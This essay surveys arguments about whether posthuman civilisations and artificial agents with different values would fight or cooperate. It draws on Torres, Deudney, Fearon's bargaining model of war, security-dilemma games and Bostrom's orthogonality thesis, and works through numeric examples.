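# Conflict and cooperation between beings with different minds and values

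## Posthumans, different minds and the terms of conflict

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and whose body, mind or motives differ greatly from those of people alive now. The word covers people who have altered themselves with drugs, genetic changes or implants. Many writers extend it to digital minds, such as a copy of a human brain running on a computer, and some extend it to artificial agents that were never human. Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers have asked whether such beings could live alongside one another without fighting, and what they would need to cooperate.

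Suppose that humans settle a planet of the star Gliese 581, about 20 light-years away. A radio message takes about 20 years to get there, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. Torres, who writes on threats to human survival and used this planet as an example in Nautilus in 2018, expects such populations to diverge. Natural selection would act on them in different surroundings. More importantly, they would redesign their own brains and bodies, and their languages, religions and governments would change too. Some thousands of years later, the two civilisations no longer want the same things or think in the same way, and each can reach the planets of a third star. Will they fight over those planets, and does the answer depend on how different they have become?

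### What can differ

The two civilisations may differ in their values (what they want for its own sake), their beliefs about the world, or their ways of thinking (how they get from evidence to belief and from belief to action). These differences are easy to confuse in a quarrel. If one side wants the third star left alone because it thinks life has begun there, and the other has looked and found none, they disagree about a fact, and a better telescope may settle it. If both accept that the planets are lifeless and one side still wants them untouched, they disagree about values, and better observations won't settle that.

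Differences in belief ought to be the easiest to resolve, because the two sides can share information. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) adopts the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two fully rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its likelihood. If their estimates differ, at least one of them knows something the other does not. Fearon allows that real analysts can share all their facts and still disagree, because the world is complicated and some people handle the complexity better than others. He was thinking of human military staffs, whose brains all work in much the same way. Such disagreements could be far more common between minds with different architectures, and exchanging data would not resolve them.

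In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only to observers who have never met anything but humans. He thinks an evolved alien would quite likely have motives related to food, injury and offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. A digital copy of a human brain lies somewhere in between, since it might inherit the original's motives and then lose them as it changes. Two civilisations with a common ancestor could therefore share a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how each came about.

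Growing intelligence would not bring their values together either, if Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is right. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. It is about which minds are possible, not which are easy to build. Bostrom allows for marginal exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that beliefs do not motivate action without some desire supports the thesis, although Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive if Hume were wrong. If the thesis holds, two civilisations might agree on every fact and still have different ends, even if, as Bostrom also argues, they wanted many of the same means.

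Values can differ in several ways, which lead to very different conflicts. Sometimes each party wants things for itself, as when each person values his or her own pleasure. *Everyone else prefers laws to values*, a blog post replying to the economist Robin Hanson, calls such values *indexical*. Sharing them doesn't guarantee harmony, since two people may both want the only seat. People with different indexical values may get on well, because a neighbour's taste for croquet doesn't bother anyone. The post points out that people who hope AI will share human values usually mean something stronger, that the AI should care whether *humans* get what they enjoy.

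A party may instead want the whole world arranged in a certain way. If one civilisation wants every habitable planet full of minds and another wants them all wild, being left alone will satisfy neither, because each counts what the other does with its own planets as a loss.

A party may also want the other harmed. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a human's), Jesse Clifton describes an agent as purely spiteful if it behaves as though it were minimising whatever another agent wants. He thinks pure spite is unlikely on its face. Indifference is easy to mistake for spite, and the standard example of an alien mind in this literature, a machine that cares only about paperclips, is indifferent to others rather than spiteful.

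### A dilemma without fellow feeling

That machine appears in a well-known version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, the simplest model of how two parties can each act sensibly and both end up worse off. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore gets a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of nothing if the other defects. Since each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

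Textbooks usually present the prisoner's dilemma as a story about two arrested criminals. Each faces a year in prison, and by testifying can take a year off his own sentence while adding two years to his partner's. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) calls this version fake because readers have to pretend not to care about the partner, which normal people cannot do. Most people feel some sympathy or some sense of honour or fairness, so they do not really prefer to go free while the partner serves three years. Once such feelings count, the prison terms are no longer the players' true payoffs, and the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

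He therefore replaces the partner with something nobody could sympathise with. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a *paperclip maximiser* from another universe, which wants to use it to make paperclips. The maximiser feels neither pleasure nor pain and cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans have nothing to offer it or threaten it with. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each has one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it.

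| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser cooperates | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips |
| Maximiser defects | no lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Here a decent person does want to defect, because giving up a billion lives so that a machine can have two paperclips seems monstrous. But the logic is the same as before. The maximiser cares as little about human deaths as humans care about its paperclips, and it reasons in the same way, so both sides defect even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Clifton calls such a result *costly conflict*, meaning that every party prefers some other outcome to the one they get.

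A reader who teaches game theory objected in the comments that textbooks already say payoffs should cover everything a player cares about, including sympathy. Yudkowsky replied that students don't grasp this until they see an example in which the numbers really are what the players want. His version also isolates the question of whether players can cooperate without sympathy, which the example of the criminals blurs. When two humans cooperate in a laboratory game, it's hard to know whether they have escaped the dilemma or merely like each other. For humans and the maximiser to both cooperate, they would need a reason other than sympathy.

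Another commenter modelled sympathy by supposing that a player gives weight *a* to its own gain and weight *b* to the other's, with *a* + *b* = 1. If the standard payoffs above are sums of money, then against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5*a* and cooperating is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*b* and defecting is worth 2. Cooperating is better in both cases when *b* is above 0.4, so players with that much sympathy will cooperate without any contract. Below 0.4, defecting is better in both cases. Sympathy can therefore fall short of impartiality (*b* = 0.5) and still sustain cooperation, but a moderate loss of it can bring the dilemma back. Torres worries that diverging species may come to doubt whether the others are conscious, which would push *b* towards zero.

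### Why fighting is a puzzle

The players in Yudkowsky's story cannot negotiate, but civilisations usually can, even if slowly, and this makes war between them harder to explain than it looks. Fearon's paper starts from the observation that war destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start to whatever settlement the fighting eventually produces. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not find a deal that was better for both, and not only that each expected to gain from fighting.

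Fearon makes this exact. Let the good in dispute be worth 1 in total, let *p* be the probability that A wins a war and takes all of it, and let *c*A and *c*B be the costs of war to each side. War is then worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. Both sides prefer a peaceful division to war if A's share lies between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The width of this interval, called the *bargaining range*, is the sum of the two costs.

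Suppose the planets of the third star are worth 100 to whoever holds them, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A, so A accepts any share of at least 50. It is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B accepts any division that gives A at most 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. The *disagreement point* is the pair of values they get if talks fail, 50 for A and 30 for B. These add up to 80 rather than 100 because the two sides lose a total of 20 by fighting.

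If A would win with probability 0.9, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war moves to between 80 and 100. B does badly, but still better than it would by fighting. In Fearon's own example, each side has an even chance of winning 100 dollars and pays 20 to fight. The range there is wider, between 30 and 70, because fighting costs more.

The calculation does not depend on what A and B want the planets for, so it would be the same if A wanted to fill them with choirs and B wanted to turn them into paperclips. It does depend on how much they want them, because Fearon measures the cost of war against the value of the prize. If A came to care ten times as much about the planets while minding its losses no more than before, its cost would fall from 10 to 1, and it would hold out for 59. The bargaining range would narrow to between 59 and 70, but it would not disappear.

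The result rests on assumptions that Fearon considers mild, at least for states. It assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently, and that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share with the same average value. It also assumes that the parties can divide the good or, if it is indivisible, can use side-payments or draw lots, and that neither enjoys fighting for its own sake. It is less obvious that every posthuman would meet these conditions, since humans' dislike of ruinous gambles came from a particular history. Where the conditions hold, Fearon attributes war mainly to two causes, which are that each side hides information about its strength or resolve, and that a party would later have reason to break its promises. Clifton places the prisoner's dilemma under the second cause, because both prisoners would sign a binding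 contract to cooperate if they could.

### Two ways for cooperation to be unstable

Finding a deal and keeping it are separate problems. Writers on the subject often call an arrangement "unstable", but they use the word in two different senses.

An agreement is unstable, in one sense, when a party gains by leaving it. A division that gives A only 45 is unstable in this sense because A can get 50 by fighting. So is mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

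In the other sense, cooperation is unstable when less cooperative types spread and displace the cooperators, which can happen without anyone choosing it. Biologists study this with the game of Hawk and Dove, in which Hawks fight for a resource and Doves share it or back off. In a population of Doves, each gets half the resource at every meeting. A single Hawk among them gets all of it and so leaves more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the usual test for whether a strategy is *evolutionarily stable*. The strategy must do at least as well against itself as any mutant does against it. If a mutant does equally well, the strategy must also do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Dove fails this test because a Hawk does better against a Dove than another Dove does.

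Some cooperative strategies do much better than Dove. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, studied pairs of players who may meet again and so can reciprocate. They concluded from a mathematical model and a computer tournament that cooperation based on reciprocity can start in an uncooperative world and can resist invasion once it is fully established. The best-known such rule, tit for tat, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, note that its stability is disputed. One difficulty, by the test above, is that tit for tat has no advantage over a mutant that always cooperates, because the mutant does exactly as well against both tit-for-tat players and its own kind. If enough of these unconditional cooperators accumulate, a defector can exploit them.

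An agreement can fail even if no government ever has a reason to break it. Suppose the two civilisations divide the planets 60 to 40, and neither could gain by war. A few settlers on one side ignore the treaty's limits and put everything they have into making more settlers. Their descendants may come to outnumber everyone else's, until hardly anybody remains who cares about the treaty.

### Four views

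There are four broad views on whether posthumans who differ from one another would fight. Torres argues that divergence itself will lead humanity's descendants to mistrust one another and arm themselves, making war extremely hard to avoid. Those who start from Fearon's model, as Clifton does for artificial agents, reply that wars happen when bargaining fails, and that bargaining can succeed or fail whatever the parties value. Hanson thinks good law matters more than shared values, because beings with quite different aims can prosper together if they respect the same rules and trade. Others doubt that peace among independent powers can last unless their values merge or a single authority stands above them all. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines such an authority as a single decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

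## The view that diverging posthuman species will fight out of fear

Émile P. Torres put forward the argument from fear in 2018, under the name Phil Torres, in an article for the journal Futures and in the Nautilus essay about Gliese 581. Torres expects humanity's descendants to become so unlike one another that none can tell whether the others mean harm, and thinks that even peaceful beings in that position would arm themselves out of fear and might strike first. If so, settling space could raise the risk of human extinction, which its advocates usually promise it will lower.

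### From divergence to distrust

The argument starts with space settlers diverging biologically, partly through natural selection but mostly through redesigning themselves. Torres expects this to happen on large rotating space stations as well as on planets, and thinks it could produce beings with new emotions, new mental abilities and very different lifespans.

Torres thinks that as their cultures changed too, each species would find it harder to understand why the others behave as they do, and some languages might become so alien that communication would be almost impossible. A species that wanted nothing its neighbours had might still frighten them, because they would have no way of knowing its intentions.

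Torres adds that some species may doubt whether others are conscious. People kick stones without guilt because they believe stones feel nothing. If one species came to believe the same about another, it might see nothing wrong in killing members of the other, though this belief alone would not give it a reason to attack.

Torres infers from all this that trust will fail. This step is weaker than the ones before it, because one species can have reason to trust another without understanding it. If a neighbouring species has kept to its own planets for ten thousand years, that is some evidence that it will continue to, even if nobody knows why. Torres's inference is stronger when the species have little history with each other, or when one of them has recently redesigned itself and its past behaviour is a poor guide.

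### A spiral between peaceful neighbours

In Torres's example, someone who distrusts a neighbour starts carrying a knife for protection. The neighbour takes the knife as a threat and buys a gun, which seems to confirm the first person's suspicion. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*. Each side's defences look to the other like preparations for attack, so both arm and become less safe.

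A simple game shows how fear alone can lead to war. Two civilisations each decide whether to hold back or attack, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one civilisation's losses, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other holds | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 9 |
| Attack | 1 | 4 |

Neither civilisation gains from war here. One that attacks a neighbour who would have held back loses 1, so both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But a civilisation loses 9 if it holds back and is attacked, and only 4 if both attack at once.

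Let *q* be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. The expected loss from holding back is then 9*q*. The expected loss from attacking is 1 × (1 − *q*) + 4*q*, or 1 + 3*q*. This is smaller than 9*q* when *q* is above one in six. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected loss is 0.9 from holding back and 1.3 from attacking, so a peaceful civilisation holds back. At 20 per cent, the losses are 1.8 and 1.6, so the same civilisation attacks.

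This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even if it is sure the other will cooperate. Here each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and it attacks only because it is unsure.

Divergence can make war more likely in this game by raising *q*, if strange neighbours seem more dangerous, or by lowering the cost of attacking a neighbour who would have held back. Suppose guilt makes up half of that cost, and the attackers stop feeling it because they have decided that their victims feel nothing. The cost then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk at which a civilisation attacks falls from one in six to one in eleven.

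### How a few hostile parties can frighten everyone

One in six is a high risk to assign to a neighbour who has done nothing. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a much smaller suspicion can grow. In its model, two governments each decide whether to acquire new weapons, without knowing how much the other wants them. Each government almost certainly prefers that neither arm, but there is a small chance that it is a hostile type that will arm whatever the other does.

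The same reasoning applies to the two civilisations. Suppose that of every 100 kinds of neighbour either might face, 2 would attack in any case. Another 3 are so nervous that a 2 per cent risk would make them attack. That raises the risk to 5 per cent, which makes another 6 attack. At 11 per cent another 7 attack, which brings the risk to 18 per cent. The other 82 kinds are the peaceful civilisations of the example, which attack once the risk passes one in six, or about 17 per cent. So they attack as well, although only 2 kinds in 100 were hostile to begin with.

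This chain depends on the nervous types. If the other 98 kinds were all as calm as the civilisations in the example, the risk would stay at 2 per cent and none of them would attack. Baliga and Sjöström make this point about an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which contained only greedy states and states that wanted security, and in which a few greedy states do not frighten the rest into arming. In their own model the governments' motives vary continuously, and with enough uncertainty about how much each side gains or loses, an arms race becomes certain however rare the hostile types are. The governments in this model are fully rational, whereas the political scientist Robert Jervis had thought that such spirals needed some irrationality.

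This result supports Torres's argument better than the biology does. Human governments know roughly what range of motives to expect from each other, but species that have redesigned their own minds might have to allow for a much wider range, including many kinds of species that are nervous but neither calm nor hostile.

Talking can stop the spiral even if nobody can enforce a promise and every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful, since it wants the other to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström explain this with three types of government. A very tough one always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the other will. A fairly tough one wants to do whatever the other does, so above all it needs to know what that will be. Each government can send a conciliatory message, which makes the other side less likely to arm but leaves some doubt about what it will do, or an aggressive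 one, which removes that doubt but makes the other side more likely to arm.

The fairly tough governments therefore send the aggressive message, while the normal and very tough governments send the conciliatory one. If both messages are conciliatory, each side knows the other is either normal or very tough, and very tough governments are rare. When they are rare enough, talking reduces the probability of an arms race from 1 to almost 0.

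Baliga and Sjöström review past attempts at arms control, which had mixed results. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a pause in building warships, and Germany refused. In 1935 Germany signed a treaty limiting its fleet to 35 per cent the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to keep it. The 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union worked, perhaps because both sides were sincere.

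Posthumans would find it harder to avoid conflict by talking. Both sides have to understand the messages and have a fair idea of how common each type is, which would be hard to learn about an alien species. Talking also fails if striking first brings a large enough advantage. If attacking an unprepared neighbour brought a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 1, the game above would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a civilisation would attack even if it fully believed the other's reassurances. Talking also does not help if the danger is a false alarm from a faulty warning system. Distance could make false alarms worse, because astronomers near one star see another star's planets as they were years ago.

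### Government and deterrence across light-years

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people who fear one another should set up a ruler with a monopoly on force, which he called the *Leviathan*. Torres accepts that this works within states, and cites Steven Pinker's view that governments are a major reason violence has declined. But police can do little if they arrive three weeks after a robbery, and Torres thinks distance would make any interstellar government far slower than that.

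Gliese 581 d, a reported planet whose existence is disputed, would be 20.4 light-years from Earth. News of an attack on a colony there would take 20.4 years to reach Earth. A ship that left at once and travelled at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 81.6 years, so help would arrive 102 years after the attack. A government on Earth would not learn for a further 20 years whether the ship had arrived safely.

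Kevin Kohler used the history of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to estimate how far a government can reach. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, reports his conclusion that messages should take no more than about three months each way, and an army no more than about six. Mars is within those limits, but Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away and far outside them. Even a ship that could travel at one and a half times the speed of light would take about 32 months to get there.

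In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), a reply to Torres, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković argues that Torres wrongly treats very different kinds of settlement as one. Signals take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades between nearby stars. Ćirković compares the delays between nearby stars to those in ancient empires, a comparison he finds especially apt if people come to live much longer than they do now. He thinks only delays of thousands or millions of years, across a whole galaxy or between galaxies, would have the effects that Torres describes.

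He is right that distance alone would not prevent a common government in the solar system. His comparison with ancient empires is less convincing, since Kohler studied such empires and found a limit of months. A longer life might make a ruler more patient, but it would not bring help to a colony before a war there ended. Torres's objection therefore holds even for the nearest stars, at least against a government that waits for reports before sending help. It is weaker against a singleton that already has loyal agents in every system.

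The other remedy Torres considers is deterrence. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other in return for a nuclear attack. Such a threat works only if the victim would know who attacked and could still retaliate. Torres doubts that either condition would be met. There might be billions of species, many of them close enough to be suspects. The weapons might include redirected asteroids, lasers and others nobody has yet imagined, and Torres argues that defences have often lagged behind weapons. A species left defenceless for even a short time could be wiped out before it caught up.

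Torres's argument about identifying attackers depends on many species existing. If there were only two or three inhabited systems, a victim would have little doubt about who had attacked it. The argument applies better to a crowded galaxy in the distant future than to the long period before it, when a few civilisations could reach agreements.

Torres concludes that if deterrence fails, a species has a reason to attack even without malice, because it may fear that its neighbour will attack in the distant future. Even if the neighbour has only a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any century, the chance that it will have attacked at least once passes one in six after 19 centuries. But a species can spend those centuries building defences and watching its neighbour, and it can still attack later if the threat grows. To justify an early attack, it would need to think that its chance of winning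 was falling, or that its neighbour would attack without warning.

The Futures article also considers whether peace could last without a government. Some scholars hold that democracies rarely fight each other, and others say the same of countries that trade. Torres answers that nothing guarantees that space colonies will be democracies or will trade. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher notes that Torres sometimes seems to claim only that a catastrophic war would be possible, and sometimes that it would be likely. Showing that peace isn't guaranteed establishes only that such a war is possible.

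### Deudney's version inside the solar system

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres's article, makes a similar argument about much shorter distances in *Dark Skies* (2020). He expects that humans living on several planets would form an anarchy "highly prone to total war", in which Earth would have many disadvantages. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* traces this argument to the realist school of international relations, which uses "anarchy" to mean that no higher authority can reliably settle disputes. Deudney also fears that life in space will produce new species. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan 2024) quotes his advice to avoid ambitious expansion into space "for at least several centuries".

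According to Al Globus, a critic of the book writing in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Deudney thinks that frontiers tend to be violent and that settlers may live apart for so long that they have little fellow feeling when they meet again. The stronger group might then have few qualms about exterminating the weaker. Some groups might want Earth because it suits life so well. Another critic, the engineer Kenneth Roy, points out that a single isolated settlement could start such a conflict by producing beings hostile to humans, even if Earth and most settlements agreed not to modify people.

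Deudney also points out that species could attack one another with diseases. As long as everyone is human, anyone who releases a deadly enough germ risks dying of it. According to Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a review of the book, he argues that this restraint disappears once the two sides differ biologically. In the game above, attacking would become less risky for the attacker. The reviewer doubts that the danger is new, since smallpox devastated the peoples of the Americas even though they and the Europeans were the same species. He thinks the danger depends more on how quickly defences develop than on how far species diverge. Ćirković, answering a similar claim by Torres, adds that most germs can harm several species, and that smallpox was the only major disease in human history confined to one. There are therefore few natural models for a germ that harms only one species,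 although an engineer might still design one.

Asteroids are central to Deudney's case, because people who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also learn to push one towards it. Globus replies that hitting a planet is much harder than missing it. An attacker would often have to change the asteroid's course years or decades in advance, while any sensible defence programme would be tracking it. Nuclear weapons are smaller, easier to aim and easier to hide. This weakens Deudney's argument about asteroids, but anyone who fears an attack would still have nuclear weapons to worry about. Milligan suggests that the danger from asteroids might be greatest for a limited period, as the danger of nuclear war was during the Cold War, because the skills needed to aim an asteroid would also help to divert it.

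Deudney thinks that the geography of the solar system would make it impossible to govern the separate colonies together, and that their people would come to differ in their values and bodies. Signal delay can be at most part of the reason the colonies would be ungovernable, since messages between the planets take hours at most and Mars falls within Kohler's limits. Deudney also warns that military threats from space would push Earth towards an authoritarian world government. Both predictions depend partly on how people choose to organise themselves over the next few centuries. Milligan agrees that space technology brings military risks, but he doubts that anyone can foresee where expansion into space will lead, because too many other things are changing at the same time.

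### Enhanced and unenhanced humans on one planet

Others made the argument from fear before Torres and Deudney, without mentioning space. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for an international treaty against cloning and against genetic changes that children could inherit. They feared that such changes would produce a new posthuman species that regarded ordinary humans as inferior and fit to enslave or kill. Ordinary humans, they added, might expect this and try to kill the posthumans first.

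The treaty's proponents give species so much weight because they see belonging to the human species as "central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights", a line quoted in IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, an essay that opposes the treaty. If rights depend on species, each species has reason to fear that the other will not recognise its rights. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, distinguishes this worry from more common objections to genetic enhancement, which concern fairness and the relations between parents and children.

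In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Bostrom doubted that enhancement would divide humanity into two camps. He thought people would more probably modify themselves in different ways and to different degrees, so that the enhanced and the unenhanced overlapped. He pointed out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10 per cent. They don't, which suggested to him that a well-organised society can survive even if it contains many groups strong enough to destroy the rest.

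Bostrom's reply works well for people who live together. They share courts and police, and anyone planning to attack the unenhanced would find that many of the intended allies had unenhanced relatives. But the reply depends on these conditions, and populations isolated around different stars would lack them. They would have no common courts and could become distinct species with nobody in between. Torres's argument is stronger than the earlier one in this respect, although it concerns a much more distant future.

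Several critics of Torres and Deudney think that the dangerous kind of divergence will happen on Earth anyway. Gottlieb expects it to come from implants and nanotechnology, and Roy from genetic engineering. Ćirković argues that aggressive posthumans would find it much easier to reach their enemies on one planet than across thousands of light-years. He adds that if Torres were right that diversity leads to war, we would have to suppress it on Earth too, by force if necessary. He finds this repugnant, and thinks that attempts to impose uniformity have caused the worst atrocities in history. Even if he is right about history, a repugnant conclusion can still be true. His point about distance is a stronger objection, because it suggests that the danger Torres describes is real but greater on Earth than in space.

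### Whether posthumans would be aggressive

Ćirković's first objection is that Torres imagines posthumans with human instincts. Humans are aggressive, defend territory and favour their relatives because natural selection made them so. A civilisation of digital minds might have no genes to pass on and no scarcity of living space. His example is Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which minds that run on computers can copy themselves, send the copies to other galaxies and later merge with any copies that are willing. Ćirković expects such civilisations to be much more peaceful than biological ones. He accepts that goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, but says that anyone who thinks they are the main cause of war has to prove it.

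The objection works against part of Hobbes's account of violence, but not against the security dilemma. In Danaher's summary of that account, people fight over scarce things, for safety, and for a reputation that will deter others. Posthumans might well lose the taste for territory and status. But the civilisations in the game above want neither, and they attack only because they expect to lose more by waiting. To behave as they do, a posthuman needs only to prefer survival to destruction, and almost any goal gives it a reason to, since it cannot pursue the goal if it no longer exists.

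Ćirković also argues that posthumans would be less varied than Torres supposes. He accepts Bostrom's thesis that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence, but denies that all goals would be equally common. He argues that a machine that wanted to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted paperclips, if they began with equal resources. He expects competition to make pointless goals very rare.

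This reduces the range of neighbours a species would have to worry about. But the goals that survive may be the ones that suit expansion and war, so species could still have reason to fear each other. Ćirković expects digital minds to be peaceful because they no longer face natural selection, yet his argument relies on something very like natural selection to get rid of the paperclip makers.

### Whether isolated civilisations would have any reason to fight

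Danaher objects that isolation should make war less likely. In Hobbes's account, people fight over scarce resources with rivals within reach. Colonies that do not share resources and rarely communicate have nothing to compete for, however strange they become to one another. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. Earth, with its growing population and limited resources, seems to him more dangerous.

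Ćirković argues that civilisations would have little reason to fight over resources. Even if they had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy, billions of stars would still be undefended, and anyone who wanted more energy or materials could take them from an empty system instead of fighting for an inhabited one. The defenders of an inhabited system could also destroy whatever the invaders had come for. He thinks wars to spread a religion or an ideology would be rare too, because sending ideas by radio takes far fewer resources.

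These arguments rule out greed as a motive for most interstellar wars, at least until the empty stars run out, but they are less effective at ruling out fear. A civilisation that attacks out of fear does not want its neighbour's planets, so empty planets elsewhere make no difference to it. In answer to Danaher's question, people would care about neighbours 200 light-years away if those neighbours could destroy them.

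Distances too great for a common government may still allow an attack. A ruler has to receive news and respond while it still matters, but an attacker can launch a weapon and wait centuries for it to arrive, as long as the target has not moved or prepared in the meantime. Distance does make an attack slower and harder to plan.

### Whether an attacker could win

How much these species would have to fear from each other depends on what their weapons could do. Torres's Futures article mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković shows how implausible this is. Pulling all the stars of the Milky Way apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy. Including dark matter, which he left out, would make the figure about ten times larger. The process would also take tens or hundreds of millions of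 years, so the victims would have plenty of time to respond. Torres's other example, a particle accelerator that triggers a collapse of space, depends on speculative physics.

A frightened civilisation doesn't need to destroy a galaxy. Roy exaggerates when he says that a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer". A 100-tonne object at that speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, or roughly 10,000 megatons of TNT, far less than the energy of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The impact would still be a catastrophe for whoever lived where it landed, and a civilisation that can send one such object can probably send many.

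Ćirković thinks that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. They would know their own system and could concentrate their forces there, while the attackers would have to bring everything across light-years. He makes an exception for a large gap in technology, which he considers very unlikely between two branches of humanity. His argument is persuasive about invasion, which requires attackers to supply their forces and hold what they take. It is less persuasive about bombardment, which requires neither.

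The argument from fear depends more on the balance between attack and defence than on how different the two species are. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later model in which aggression on one side encourages aggression on the other when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects its opponent to be aggressive becomes more inclined to back down.

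In the earlier game, defences would give a civilisation less reason to attack first. A civilisation that holds back and is attacked loses 9, so it attacks if it thinks the risk of being attacked is above one in six. If it cut this loss to 5 by digging deep shelters or spreading its people over several systems, it would attack only if it thought the risk was above one in two, even if its neighbour were just as alien as before. Torres expects weapons to stay ahead of such defences because they have often done so in the past, while Ćirković expects the reverse because fighting across light-years is difficult. Neither estimates how much of a civilisation would survive a surprise bombardment.

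## The view that wars come from failed bargains, whatever the parties value

The frightened civilisations in the earlier game attacked each other without trying to negotiate. On the bargaining view, their failure to negotiate is what needs explaining. Different values give two parties something to disagree about, but fighting harms them both, so they will go to war only if something prevents a deal that both would prefer.

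Fearon thinks that many familiar explanations of war don't explain why states fail to reach an agreement that would spare them the fighting. Scholars often say that states fight because no world government stops them. He accepts that this matters, but a state that is free to fight still has a reason to avoid the damage of war if it could get the same result by agreement. He objects to the security dilemma on similar grounds, because even if one state's defences make its neighbour less safe, the two might still have agreed to limit them.

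States with opposed interests have often agreed to a sale instead of going to war. Before the age of nationalism, princes bought and sold land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898, President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries still went to war.

Clifton builds on Fearon's work and describes four main obstacles to a deal. Two of them, hidden information and unreliable promises, are the main causes of war that Fearon identified. The other two are that the parties may want something they can neither divide nor draw lots for, and that they may commit themselves to incompatible demands.

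### Hidden strength

Suppose again that the planets of the third star are worth 100 and that a war would inflict losses of 10 on each civilisation. This time B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only B knows which. A would win with probability 0.4 against a strong B and 0.8 against a weak one.

| | If B is strong | If B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to A | 30 | 70 |
| Value of war to B | 50 | 10 |

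A can make one offer, which B must either accept or answer with war. If A offers 50, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 50. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a strong B fights and A ends up with 30. Since B is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer gives A 60 on average, more than the certain 50. A therefore makes the low offer, despite the even chance of war.

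More generally, if A makes an offer *x* that only a weak B would accept, A gets 65 − *x*/2 on average. This is more than 50 whenever *x* is below 30, so A prefers the risk at any such offer. A's best offer is 10, the least a weak B will accept.

A would make the safe offer instead if war cost each side more than 20, or if A were less uncertain about B. Suppose A would win with probability 0.55 against a strong B and 0.65 against a weak one. A strong B would then accept 35, leaving A with 65, while the best risky offer would give A only 60 on average. When the two types are equally likely, the risk is worth taking only if the difference between them, as a share of the prize, exceeds the combined cost of war. That difference is 40 in the first case and only 10 in the second, while the combined cost is 20 in both.

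If B tells A that it is strong, A has no reason to believe it, because a weak B would say the same to get 50 instead of 10. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements that do not themselves leave B worse off change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not choose its demands at random. To be believed, B has to do something a weak B would not dare to do, such as mobilising its forces, and doing so may itself lead to war.

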